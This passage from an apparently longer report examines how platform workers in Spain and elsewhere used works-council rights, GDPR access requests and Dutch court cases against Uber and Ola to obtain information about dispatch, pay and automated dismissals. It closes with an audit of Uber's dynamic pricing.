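Riders whom a platform treated as self-employed had no works council to receive the algorithm's parameters, even if the law presumed they were employees. This excluded a large part of the workforce. Glovo, which had about 41% of the delivery market by one estimate, announced only in December 2024 that it would stop using self-employed riders, and it said it would have to reclassify 15,000 people. For more than three years after the rider law took effect, these riders therefore had no works council that could ask how Glovo allocated orders to them.

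Glovo also had some employed riders, whose elected representatives could have asked for the dispatch rules under Article 64.4.d. Self-employed riders might have benefited too if the same software served both groups. But the representatives could bargain only for employees, and their duty of secrecy would have made it hard to share what they learned.

Glovo riders told the researchers that self-employed riders could see more about their own work than employees could, including kilometres travelled and delivery history. An employed rider's works council might therefore have a right to the formula while the rider herself knew less about her own deliveries than a self-employed rider did.

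### What companies sent when workers asked for their data

The GDPR's right of access does not depend on a works council or on employment status, so in principle it fills both gaps. Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues tested it during 2024 for GDPoweR, an EU-funded project that helped platform workers in five countries obtain their data to check collective agreements. The researchers asked for everything the companies held about each worker, including information on automated decisions.

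The researchers first had ride-hailing drivers submit nine requests themselves. Many workers did not know where to send a request or had no time to complete one, and some had only a phone. The companies' web forms sometimes limited the length of the text or did not accept attachments, and the intermediary companies had no online form. The researchers therefore took over the correspondence, with the workers' authorisation, and sent 11 requests to Glovo and nine to Just Eat. In late 2024 they appealed for more drivers on social media. Fifteen expressed interest, but this led to only two more requests.

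The researchers count 32 requests, although the rounds they describe add up to 31, and they received ten replies. Some requests went unanswered because of errors in sending or receiving them, so a missing reply was not necessarily a refusal. The researchers found these errors when they contacted the companies again, and several replies arrived after that.

| Company | Replies | What the workers received | What the files lacked | Answer about automated decisions |
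|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glovo | 5 | A PDF listing each order, with the time of its creation, the shop, the delivery address, the purchase price and whether the rider delivered it | Shifts, pick-up and delivery times, distances, coordinates, riders' pay | Software alone makes no decision that significantly affects riders |
| Just Eat | 3 | Five spreadsheets covering contracts, hourly wages, shifts, absences, delivery times and distances, pick-up and delivery coordinates, log-ins and sanctions | Acceptance rates, customer ratings, internal rankings, messages | Software may pick the order that takes the rider least time, with human oversight |
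| Servicar | 1 | Copies of documents such as the contract, identity card and driving licence | Trips, working time, pay, performance | The company makes no automated decisions |
| Moove Cars | 1 | A spreadsheet of personal details and a few facts about the job, such as the hire date | Trips, working time, pay, performance | None |

Some files were much more useful than others. A Glovo rider could count her orders but could not calculate her hourly pay, because the file showed the price of the customer's purchase but not what Glovo had paid her or how long she had worked. She also could not measure her routes, because the file named each shop without giving its address. Glovo sent the same data fields to employed and self-employed riders.

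Just Eat's files were much better because they recorded when each rider accepted, collected and delivered an order, and how far away the restaurant was. With files from many riders on the same evening, a union could begin to test whether the nearest rider usually got the order. Three replies were far too few for that, and a full test would also need the internal rankings, if Just Eat keeps any. A missing field does not prove that the company withheld data.

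Servicar and Moove Cars, the two intermediary companies, sent almost nothing about the work itself. Servicar told the driver that it made no automated decisions. This may be true, since the platform's software assigns the trips, but it doesn't tell her how she gets them. She would have to send another request to the platform.

Glovo told riders that people intervened in its decisions and that it created no profiles from their personal data. Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues found such denials hard to reconcile with the way platforms organise work. Glovo's reply closely follows the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, but Glovo did not say what those people do or how often they overrule the software. A works council could ask for both details under Article 64.4.d of the Workers' Statute.

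The researchers had tried to recruit works council members and union delegates because they expected them to have more protection against dismissal. Even so, they found that fear of retaliation was the main difficulty on the workers' side, and it discouraged many interested people from making a request. Drivers had some reason to worry, since union representatives in ride-hailing reported that companies had sanctioned, pressured and dismissed workers' representatives for their union activity.

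The researchers therefore recommend that workers' representatives use the collective right to information instead. A works council can ask about the dispatch rules without exposing any one rider, but to check the answer it would still need members willing to share files like Just Eat's.

The test was small, and the researchers say it cannot represent platform work in Spain. Only one worker at each intermediary company received a reply, and most participants came through unions or were already interested enough to volunteer. The companies may also have behaved differently because they received many similar requests in a short time or because the researchers had contacted them. The results do show that workers using the same legal right can receive anything from five detailed spreadsheets to a copy of their own driving licence.

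### One rider's working hours

Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues used one Just Eat rider's file to check whether the company had kept to the 2021 agreement. The file recorded the start and end of every shift from November 2022 to July 2024, so they could compare the rider's hours with the limits the unions had negotiated.

| Rule in the agreement | What the rider's shifts showed |
|---|---|
| At most 9 hours a day | Longest day 9 hours |
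| At least 16 hours a week for part-time riders | Shortest week 20 hours |
| At most 1,792 hours a year | 1,626 hours in 2023, the only complete year |
| At least 12 hours between one day's work and the next | No shorter rest between scheduled shifts |
| Two uninterrupted days off a week | Two consecutive days off each week |

By this measure, Just Eat had complied with every rule. The researchers then rechecked the rest periods using the times the rider had actually logged in and out of the app, and found that some were only 10 hours long.

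For example, a rider whose schedule ends at 23:00 and resumes at 11:00 the next day has exactly 12 hours off. If her deliveries overrun and she logs out at midnight, then logs in early at 10:00, her rest falls to 10 hours, but an inspector who looked only at the schedule would still see 12 and find nothing wrong.

Log-in times are not perfect evidence either, because a rider might leave the app open after work, or open it early without taking an order. Anyone accusing the company of breaking the agreement would first have to compare the log-ins with delivery times, which Just Eat's files also contain. Still, the rider and her union now had specific dates to ask about, which they could not have got from the rule alone.

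The file also exposed a weakness in the unions' agreement. The rider sometimes worked ten days in a row without a breach of the weekly rest rule. She had Monday and Tuesday off in one week and Saturday and Sunday off in the next, so each week contained two consecutive days off, but she worked every day from the first Wednesday to the second Friday. A union that objected to such runs could ask for a limit on consecutive working days in the next agreement without knowing anything about the scheduling algorithm.

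Pay was harder to check. The researchers list only working-time rules among those they could verify. One rider's contracts in the study show an hourly wage that started at €7.80 in 2022 and reached €8.80 in March 2024, although the 2021 agreement had set a base wage of €8.50. The lower starting wage may have an innocent explanation, such as a pay component included in only one of the figures. It does not establish that Just Eat underpaid anyone, but it gives a union a reason to ask the company about it.

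This evidence came from one rider's GDPR request. It could be used to check whether Just Eat followed an agreement, but it did not show how the company's software assigned orders to riders. To turn one rider's data into leverage, the union would have to raise the short rests with the company or the Labour Inspectorate and get the schedules or the end-of-shift practice changed. Works councils may be able to find out how common short rests are, because companies give them riders' anonymised clock-in records on request.

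### The 2026 accord at Uber Eats

In October 2026 CCOO and UGT reached an agreement with Uber Eats that for the first time brought a large platform and its intermediary companies into talks that include algorithms. Earlier that year, after action by the Labour Inspectorate, Uber Eats had recognised the riders using its platform as employees. It then told the unions it intended to transfer its delivery division to a company called Quinde Crew.

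In a statement published in Tercera Información's *CCOO acuerda mejoras laborales para más de 8.000 personas repartidoras* (2026), CCOO said that almost 4,300 riders would join Quinde Crew on better terms than are usual in the sector. It said that more than 4,000 others, who already worked for Closer Logistics, which also delivers only for Uber Eats, would get the same pay improvements in stages, every four months, within a year at most.

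The accord created two bodies. A monitoring commission will check for three years that the companies keep their commitments to the riders who move to Quinde Crew. A permanent dialogue commission, which also covers Closer Logistics, will discuss jobs, pay and the distribution of working hours, and address algorithmic management and disputes over union elections. According to CCOO, the riders covered by the accord account for more than 70% of Uber Eats' operations.

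Both employers are intermediaries, so riders could have ended up like ride-hailing drivers, with one company paying them and another running the software. The dialogue commission may avoid this problem because Uber Eats is itself a party to the accord. Union members can question the company that runs the dispatch software, which Moove Cars drivers cannot do through their collective agreement.

At Uber Eats, the unions have so far secured only a commission where they can discuss algorithms. The pay rises have a timetable, but for algorithmic management CCOO's statement mentions no specific information that the company must disclose, no deadline and no right to have a rule changed. Just Eat's 2021 agreement was much more specific, and its committee still failed to start work. The Uber Eats commission has a broader agenda that includes pay and hours, which gives both sides more reason to attend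 but could also make algorithms a low priority.

CCOO describes the right of unions to participate in algorithmic management as one of the rider law's two pillars. This overstates the law, which grants only a right to information. If the unions gain a say through the new commission, they will have won it by negotiation.

In *UGT valora el acuerdo para la laboralización de autónomos en Uber Eats* (Ruiz Cercas, 2026), UGT stresses that 4,286 self-employed riders were to become employees by 30 November and that Uber Eats would pay everyone's social security contributions. The union does not mention algorithms. *Uber asume un pago de 24,7 millones para cerrar el conflicto* (Economía Digital, 2026) likewise presents the settlement as the end of a dispute over false self-employment. Neither account suggests that the unions used information about Uber Eats' software to obtain the deal.

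All the parties also called for a collective agreement covering the whole delivery sector. CCOO complained that some companies still applied "phantom" agreements, such as one for couriers from 2006. A sector-wide agreement could set common rules on algorithms, but in 2025 the unions and platforms still disagreed about whether delivery apps should have their own agreement.

### Enforcing the right to information

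The fine for ignoring Article 64.4.d, at most €7,500, gives companies little reason to comply. For Just Eat, with about 2,000 riders, the maximum is €3.75 per rider, less than half an hour's pay at the 2021 base wage. If each rider worked 1,000 hours a year at €8.80, the company's 1.5% pay rise in 2025 would add about €264,000 to the annual wage bill, or 35 times the maximum fine. A platform that expected disclosure to lead to even a small pay claim could therefore save money by withholding the information and paying the fine, unless the works council also obtained damages or went to court.

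It is hard to tell how often works councils have used the right. According to Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues, no official institution had assessed the rider law's results by May 2025. The union complaints to the Labour Inspectorate that they describe concerned more familiar matters. Unions asked the inspectorate to have Glovo's riders classified as employees, and to make Just Eat directly employ a group of riders it had hired through another company. In ride-hailing, the inspectorate argued that the working hours recorded by a platform's app were unreliable.

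Unions in both sectors have also used mediation and the courts to prevent or reduce punishments for poor performance. This gives workers leverage in individual cases, where decisions often rest on the platforms' own measurements, but the researchers do not attribute it to Article 64.4.d. A union defending a driver can challenge the employer's evidence without first obtaining the whole formula.

CCOO wants to strengthen the collective right through the courts. In 2026 it added a legal annex to its *Guía para la intervención sindical*, a guide for union representatives who deal with AI at work. The annex relies on the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on credit scores and a Spanish Supreme Court judgment from the same year. The European case concerned an individual's right under the GDPR, so CCOO has to argue that the same principles apply when a works council asks for information.

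CCOO's lawyers make that argument in a study of the two rulings. CCOO contends that an explanation must be in accessible language and allow representatives to reconstruct the criteria for a decision and detect bias or errors. It also holds that transparency requires a company to take the initiative, so waiting for questions and handing over a technical file would not be enough. The annex calls for impartial and preventive review when an employer refuses, which would make it harder for a company to decide for itself that a trade secret justified its silence.

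The study makes a union's legal case, and a court could reject the comparison. A company might accept that it must clearly explain to a rider why she lost a shift, but deny that it must give her works council enough detail to reconstruct every decision. Still, it would be odd if a works council with an express right to "parameters, rules and instructions" received a less intelligible answer than an individual phone company customer.

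Spain has extended disclosure to individual employees. Royal Decree 723/2026, which took effect on 5 October 2026, requires employers to tell each worker about the algorithmic systems they use for certain decisions. These include decisions on working hours, tasks, pay, promotion, place of work and the end of the contract, according to DiarioSabemos' *Tu jefe ya no necesita conocerte para decidir sobre ti* (2026). Employers must also explain the systems' criteria and operating rules. CCOO's Javier Pacheco welcomed the decree but said that other measures still needed legislation, according to Otero's *La IA entra en el contrato laboral* (2026).

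The decree covers employees in workplaces without elected representatives, and they do not have to draw attention to themselves by making a request. That could help with the fear that kept riders and drivers out of the GDPoweR test. The decree will probably do less for drivers who work through Uber or Cabify, because the duty still falls on the employer, and an intermediary company may know little more about the platform's dispatch rules than its drivers do.

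## What drivers won in court against Uber and Ola, and what they then received

Spain's unions pursued a collective right to information, while drivers from Britain and Portugal relied on individual rights under the GDPR. The drivers sued Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company whose parent is based in Bangalore. Two of them won a court order requiring Uber to pay €4,000 for each day it failed to explain why it had dismissed them.

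### Why British drivers sued in Amsterdam

Drivers based in the UK had begun proceedings in the Netherlands by August 2020 (Clifford Chance, 2020). James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam led the action. They also fought the British case in which the UK Supreme Court confirmed, in February 2021, that Uber drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage and holiday pay. UK Human Rights Blog (2021) describes three separate Dutch cases by a group of UK drivers and one Portuguese driver, and *Data Justice Stories* (2022) gives the number of drivers as 13. The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), of which Farrar was general secretary, and Worker Info Exchange, which he founded, supported the drivers.

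The drivers sued in the Netherlands because Uber B.V., the company that runs the platform in Europe, has its seat in Amsterdam. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* adds that Uber's data is based there. In the Ola case, the drivers also sued a Dutch company, Ola Netherlands.

In two of the three cases, the drivers wanted the information mainly as evidence in a separate dispute over whether Uber and Ola were their employers (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *The Ola & Uber judgments*). The more closely software controlled their work, the stronger their claim to be employees would be. In the third case, four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud wanted to know what they were accused of so that they could contest it.

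It was unclear how much Uber and Ola would have to tell drivers. Clifford Chance noted that no appeal court had ruled on what "meaningful information" about an automated decision meant, or on whether it had to concern the individual or could be general. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the later appeal judgments, describes a similar disagreement among scholars. Some had argued that a company need only describe in advance how its system works in general. Others replied that people cannot contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it, so the right to contest must include a right to an explanation. Gellert and his co-authors admit that they had expected these provisions to have no practical effect.

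### What the drivers lost in 2021

The Amsterdam District Court decided the three cases in March 2021. It found that the drivers were not abusing the law by asking for their data, according to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (data protection)*. People do not need a special reason to make an access request, and the drivers' wish to check that their data were correct and lawfully used was enough. This matters to unions that plan to gather evidence through such requests.

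The drivers got little else from Uber in that case. The court considered their request for all their personal data too general and said Uber could ask them to be more specific. It ordered Uber to provide the data behind their ratings, in a form that did not identify passengers. It refused most of the other items they had listed, including the tags attached to their profiles, reports based on passengers' feedback, data on their driving behaviour and information about Uber's pricing system.

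The drivers also failed to obtain an explanation of how Uber matched them with passengers. A company has to explain an automated decision only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the court held that the drivers had not adequately shown such effects. They therefore had to show how much the matching software affected them before they could find out how it worked.

Ola's drivers faced the same obstacle in challenging the software that assigned trips, profiled their earnings and detected irregularities. The court accepted that these systems had some effect on drivers' behaviour, but did not consider it significant. It ruled differently on Ola's deductions, because when Ola's computers classed a trip as invalid, they automatically imposed a financial penalty, which affected the driver's rights under her contract. Ola therefore had to tell drivers the "main assessment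 criteria and their role" in the decision, so that they could check whether the decision was correct and lawful. As far as Gellert and colleagues knew, no court in Europe had recognised a right to such an explanation before.

The four drivers who had lost their Uber accounts were less successful. Uber said its software only flagged possible fraud and its Operational Risk team then decided what to do. An account could be closed only if two members of the team agreed, according to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)*. The drivers had not contested this, and under Dutch civil procedure a court treats uncontested statements as proven. The court concluded that people had made the decisions and that Uber did not have to explain the software's logic. Gellert and his co-authors thought this part of the litigation was clear-cut because a whole team had made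 the decisions.

Another group of dismissed drivers won a far stronger order from the same court that spring. Uber had accused some of irregular trips and others of using software to manipulate its app. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court ordered Uber to take them back. The blog dates the order to 14 April, while lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022) date the judgment to 24 February and cite it as an example of Uber making automated decisions after all. The court thus reached opposite conclusions about similar dismissals within weeks, probably because the two sides had presented different material in each case. It is unclear whether Uber carried out the order or had it set aside, so the order does not prove that anyone returned to work.

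### What the Court of Appeal changed in 2023

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal granted most of what the District Court had refused. It read the right to an explanation as covering only decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement and that significantly affect the person. But it found that many more of the companies' decisions met this test than the District Court had found.

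| Decision | District Court, 2021 | Court of Appeal, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's matching of drivers and passengers | No significant effect shown | Automated decision |
| Uber's calculation of prices | Information refused | Automated decision |
| Uber's ratings of drivers | Only anonymised rating data granted | Automated decision |
| Ola's assignment of trips | No significant effect shown | Automated decision |
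| Ola's fraud probability score | Not held to be an automated decision | Automated decision |
| Uber's closure of accounts | Human decisions | Automated decisions for three of the four drivers |

Uber's "batched matching" system selects which driver is offered which passenger, and its "upfront pricing" system calculates the price of the trip. Together they largely determine what a driver earns in a shift. The court win on these systems mattered most for drivers as a group, because every driver on the app depends on both, while only some are ever accused of fraud.

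**Ratings and fraud scores.** Uber drivers had asked how the company calculated their average ratings. Ola drivers asked about a "fraud probability score" that, they said, the company kept secret and never explained. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 entry on the Ola case, the dispute also covered the company's earnings profile, and Ola had wrongly rejected the requests. If a company also uses such a score to assign work, a driver can lose trips long before she loses her account, with no dismissal to contest.

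The court had to decide whether Uber's employees had really made the decisions to close drivers' accounts. Uber's defence, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, was that a program called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of the risk team then examined each case. Uber said its internal protocols required them to consider facts besides the software's findings before confirming or ruling out fraud.

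The court did not think Uber had shown that this happened. The company had not explained how the employees' work influenced the decisions about three of the four drivers, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on the dismissals adds that the risk team was based in Kraków, and that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

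Uber gave no figures on how often its employees cleared drivers flagged by the software, and a company would probably need such figures to prove its case. A written protocol shows only what employees were supposed to do. If Uber had shown, for example, that its team examined 1,000 fraud alerts and cleared 200 of the drivers, the court would have had some reason to believe that employees could and did overrule the software.

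The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. Nobody disputed Uber's statement about the interview, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened. Uber's message to him had also described the behaviour that led to the closure, while the other three drivers had received no details. He therefore had no right to learn the software's logic, but Uber had treated him more fairly than the others by telling him what he was accused of and letting him respond. The interview does not prove that he was guilty, and the software may still have influenced the people who spoke to him.

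Metikoš criticises this limit on the right. The court relied on the English and French versions of Article 15 to exclude partly automated decisions, but he argues that both can be read more broadly, because the words "at least in those cases" may refer to automated decision-making in general. The Austrian data protection authority took the broader view in 2020, when it ordered an explanation of a process that was not fully automated. Under the Dutch court's reading, a company can avoid the duty to explain by giving an employee a real role in the decision, even if the employee usually follows the software's recommendation.

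Uber and Ola also argued that disclosure would expose their trade secrets. Uber said that people could use information about its anti-fraud processes to evade them, and that competitors could benefit too. The court rejected this argument for two reasons. First, as BDK Advokati notes, the GDPR's explicit exception for other people's rights concerns the copy of personal data and does not mention information about automated decisions. Second, Dutch law allowed companies to refuse requests when refusal was necessary and proportionate to protect others, but withholding everything was not necessary or proportionate, since the companies could have protected their secrets by disclosing only part of the information.

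The drivers were entitled to the factors behind each decision, their relative weights "at an aggregate level", and enough information to understand the reasons for the decision. It is debatable how specific to the individual driver the explanation must be. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) reads the ruling as requiring only aggregate weights, which describe the system as a whole, but Metikoš thinks it arguably requires an explanation of the particular decision, because the driver must be able to understand the reasons for it.

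Suppose Uber's fraud program gives 50% of the weight to unusually long routes, 30% to cancelled trips and 20% to signs that two drivers share a phone. A driver who receives these percentages knows what Uber looks for, but to contest her dismissal she also needs to know why the program flagged her. If the reason was nine long routes in March, she can show that a bridge was closed that month and she had to take detours.

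The format of the data also matters for such checks. The court held that PDF files were not a structured, machine-readable format. Data in such a format helps organisations such as Worker Info Exchange pool drivers' files. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on the Uber data case, the court gave Uber one month from being served the order to comply or face a penalty.

Uber maintained that people had reviewed the dismissals. According to the trade news site TaxiPoint, the company said the rulings concerned only "a few specific drivers" from the UK whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020. Few drivers were involved, but the legal reasoning could apply to anyone the same systems matched, priced or rated. Other drivers would still have to make their own requests and perhaps go to court.

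### The penalty for two unexplained dismissals

Six months later, the drivers returned to the District Court because Uber had not done what the appeal judges ordered. On 5 October 2023 the court ruled that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties for failing to explain the dismissal of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. The sum would grow by €4,000 a day, with no cap, until Uber complied. At that rate, €584,000 equals 146 days of non-compliance. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records the same figures.

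The fullest account is *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by ADCU, which was on the winning side. Uber had sent the drivers more information about the human review that followed the software's decision, though the Court of Appeal had dismissed that review as symbolic. It had not told them what profiling it used, which factors counted or how the software reached its result. Uber again argued that people had made the decisions and that it had to protect its security and trade secrets. The judge rejected these arguments and wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to avoid giving insight into its business and revenue model.

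Uber's reply shows that a company can send documents without disclosing anything a driver can use. The drivers already knew that Uber claimed to have reviewed their cases, but to contest the fraud findings they needed to know what the software had found.

*Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (Silicon Republic, 2023) reports that the court did accept Uber's explanation to a third driver, but doesn't give the court's reason. He was probably not the driver Uber had interviewed, because that man had lost his claim to an explanation on appeal. More likely, he was one of the three who had won, and Uber had probably told him more than it told the other two. If so, Uber could explain at least one of these dismissals to a court's satisfaction, which makes it harder to believe that secrecy prevented it from explaining the others.

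The penalty put much more pressure on Uber than Spain's rider law puts on companies there, since two days of it exceed the maximum Spanish fine for withholding information from a works council. Uber also owed the money to the drivers themselves, which gave them something to bargain with. The judge thought the payments could be a "sufficient incentive" for Uber to comply. But a year of them would come to only €1.46 million, compared with the €824,990,000 that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber in August 2026 for unlawful automated decisions (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*).

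It is unclear whether Uber paid the €584,000, whether a later ruling or settlement reduced it, and what the company eventually told the two drivers. There is also no evidence that either driver got their account back. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a page that recruits drivers for a new lawsuit, says that "robo-firing" was "successfully overturned in 2023". That fairly describes the appeal judges' view of Uber's procedure, but it doesn't show that anyone drove for Uber again. BDK Advokati's summary of the appeal judgment mentions no order to reopen an account.

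### What the Court of Justice added in 2025

The Court of Justice of the EU addressed the same issues in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian credit score. Its ruling binds courts throughout the EU, whereas the Amsterdam judgments came from one national court. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the old dispute over the right to an explanation as settled.

The duty to explain the procedure "actually applied" requires more than a list of aggregate weights. In the hypothetical fraud case, Uber would have to explain how the program had treated the driver's own routes and cancellations. Uber's reply to the two dismissed drivers would clearly not have met this duty, because it left out the automated part of the decision.

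Under the 2025 ruling, the data protection authority or the court also decides which information a company must disclose when it claims trade secrets. The Amsterdam judges had rejected a total refusal and said that Uber could disclose part of the information, which left Uber to choose the part.

This should make it harder for a company to stay silent. It could also slow cases down, because an authority or judge may have to examine each disputed item before the driver learns anything. The ruling sets no deadline for giving a dismissed worker an answer. Drivers also still face the problem Metikoš identified, because they need to show that software made the decision, or at least that the person who made it relied heavily on the software's score.

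The Austrian case was about credit, so courts still have to work out what the ruling requires for matching or pay. The Amsterdam District Court could do so in a lawsuit now before it.

### From explaining dismissals to challenging pay

In November 2025 Worker Info Exchange International, a foundation linked to the group behind the earlier cases, sent Uber a letter before legal action, demanding that it stop using dynamic pricing to set drivers' pay. *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025), an invitation from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) to its members, called this the first collective legal move of its kind for Uber drivers in the UK and Europe. The litigation funder Innsworth Capital agreed to pay for the claim, according to Litigation Finance Insider.

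Uber did not concede, and the foundation filed a collective action in Amsterdam, which the press reported on 3 September 2026. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* lists drivers in seven countries: the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland and Romania. Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* puts their number at about 241,000. The earlier cases had 13 claimants. Dutch law allows this larger claim by letting a foundation sue on behalf of people with similar interests, so drivers no longer have to sue individually.

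The claim also asks for much more than an explanation. An official extract from the writ, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, makes three allegations:

- Uber's software sets drivers' pay and assigns trips without human involvement, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR.
- Uber had no valid legal basis for training its algorithms on drivers' personal data, and did not tell drivers enough about it.
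- Uber sent drivers' data to the United States without proper safeguards from 6 August 2021 to 27 November 2023.

The foundation is asking the court to stop the first two practices, order Uber to destroy the data it used for them, and award drivers compensation. Uber categorically rejects the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

The 2023 appeal judgments help the foundation because they treated Uber's matching and pricing as automated decisions with significant effects. But that finding entitled drivers only to an explanation. Uber could still invoke the GDPR's exception for contractual necessity and argue that no person could approve the price of every trip quickly enough. The foundation says none of the exceptions applies, and it can point out that Uber used to pay drivers by time and distance. Calculating pay that way also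 requires software, but not a profile of the driver.

Part of the evidence came from access requests, which WIE International used to obtain records of actual trips. It commissioned the economics consultancy Oxera to estimate drivers' losses. Oxera provisionally found that 48% of the drivers in the Dutch data earned less per hour on balance, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7% lost an average of £5,337. These are a claimant's estimates, and drivers who asked for their data may have been unhappier with their pay than others. Still, the drivers' side could hardly have put a sum on its claim without the records.

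This use of disclosure is more promising than asking for one explanation at a time. The drivers could estimate what had happened to their pay without seeing Uber's pricing formula. They needed trip records, people able to analyse them, and someone willing to finance a long case against a large company. If the court orders Uber to stop, the company would have to change how it pays drivers and assigns trips, which none of the explanations could have made it do.

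### How far the drivers got

The drivers made most progress on the third and fourth of the five steps from disclosure to leverage. They found a forum open to them even though they had no works council and Uber did not accept that it employed them. They also made it expensive for Uber to refuse, at least by the standards of two individuals. They made less progress on disclosure itself. The Court of Appeal recognised a right to information about matching, prices, ratings, fraud scores and dismissals, but in October 2023 Uber still had not told two drivers which factors had led to the loss of their accounts, so they had no explanation to check.

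The judges mostly did not order the last step, a change in the system or the pay. Uber could have complied fully with the 2023 judgments by explaining its matching and pricing software without changing it. A driver who learned that the software had wrongly flagged her might then have used this to get her account back. That would have been leverage over a single dismissal, which is what the milder sceptics would expect.

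The penalty ruling came more than three years after the first proceedings. TaxiPoint, citing Uber's dates, reports that the company closed the drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2020, so some drivers may have waited five years. Employees with a union might manage such a wait if the union paid for the case and they still had their jobs. A dismissed driver has to find other work in the meantime and may have little use for her Uber account by the time an explanation arrives. Delay does less harm to pay claims, because a court can still award compensation for trips made years ago.

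## Whether pay and work allocation changed at Uber

Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023, two months before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that drivers could demand an explanation of Uber's pricing. By that summer, Uber had extended the system across the UK. Binns and colleagues used access requests to find out what happened to drivers' pay. They analysed more than 1.5 million trips that 258 British drivers made between 2016 and 2024.

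### How dynamic pricing splits a fare

Under the old system, a fare depended on the distance and duration of the trip, and Uber kept a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. Under dynamic pricing, Uber sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, so its take rate, the share of the fare it keeps, varies from trip to trip. Uber considers where and when the trip takes place, how likely the driver or passenger is to cancel, and other factors it has not disclosed.

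In a hypothetical example, a passenger pays £20. With a fixed take rate of 25%, Uber keeps £5 and the driver gets £15. With a take rate of 50%, each gets £10. The fixed rate also gave drivers a share of every price rise. If Uber raised the fare to £24, it had to pay the driver £18. Under dynamic pricing, it can charge £24 and still pay the driver £15.

### From data files to pay figures

Drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange to request their data from Uber. The researchers used the replies that arrived between October 2023 and December 2024, which often included years of a driver's trips. Fifteen drivers helped the researchers decide what to measure. Several wanted to know Uber's take rate, because when dynamic pricing began, their weekly earnings reports stopped showing what passengers paid.

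To calculate hourly pay, the researchers added up a driver's payments for a week, subtracted Uber's charges and divided the result by the hours worked. They did this once with Uber's definition of working time and once with the employment tribunal's, which also counts time spent waiting.

Take rates were harder to calculate because Uber listed trips and payments in separate tables with no shared trip number. The researchers matched them by time, then compared each driver's payment with the passenger's fare. They could not do this for trips between February 2022 and February 2023 because the fare column apparently contained something else in that period. They therefore used the fixed commission that Uber charged until early 2022 as their "before" take rate.

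| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, tribunal's definition | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Mean take rate | 25% | 25% |
| Median take rate | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's revenue per driver hour on trips, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |
| Hourly pay of 114 drivers who worked throughout both years | £18.52 | £17.07 |

The pay figures compare the year before dynamic pricing with the year after. The first two rows are in inflation-adjusted pounds. The revenue figures compare January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024. All pay figures are before drivers' own costs, such as fuel, insurance and maintenance.

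### More waiting and an uneven split

Hourly pay fell 14% under the tribunal's definition but only 3% under Uber's, so most of the loss came from drivers spending more of their time waiting. The ratio of the two figures suggests that drivers were on paid tasks for about 60% of their time before the change and 53% afterwards. If that share had stayed at 60%, pay under the tribunal's definition would have fallen to about £21.50 instead of £19.06. In most months since 2023, drivers spent longer waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

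Waiting time is also the audit's main evidence on work allocation. Drivers suspected that Uber's software sent them fewer offers after they refused some. The drivers whose pay held up accepted a somewhat larger share of offers, which fits that suspicion, but they may have received better offers. The files did not show why an offer went to one driver and not another, so the audit could not determine whether refusing offers led to fewer of them.

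Uber has said that its take rate remained stable, and the mean of 25% supports this, but the rate varied widely between trips. Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Only 46% of drivers still received an average of at least 75% of the fare.

Uber also tended to take a larger share of more expensive fares. Suppose a driver completes one trip for £10 and another for £40. At a fixed 25%, Uber keeps £12.50 of the £50. If it takes 5% of the cheap fare and 45% of the expensive one, its mean take rate is still 25%, but it keeps £18.50. Binns and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain how Uber's revenue per driver hour could rise by 38% while its mean take rate stayed the same. They do not say whether they adjusted the revenue figures for inflation. If they did not, rising prices probably explain a good part of the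 increase.

Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The researchers say this group lost more than the whole sample did, although its hourly pay fell by only 8%, from £18.52 to £17.07. One possible explanation is that these figures are not adjusted for inflation, which would make the real loss greater.

The researchers also conclude that inequality between drivers increased. They plotted pay separately for the 93 drivers whose pay fell and the 21 whose pay rose, and the lines, close together before February 2023, moved apart afterwards. But the lines were bound to separate because the drivers had been sorted by whether their pay rose or fell. A comparison with two earlier years would have shown how many drivers normally gain or lose. The finding that four-fifths of these drivers earned less is stronger evidence of harm than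 the widening gap.

### Whether drivers could still predict their pay

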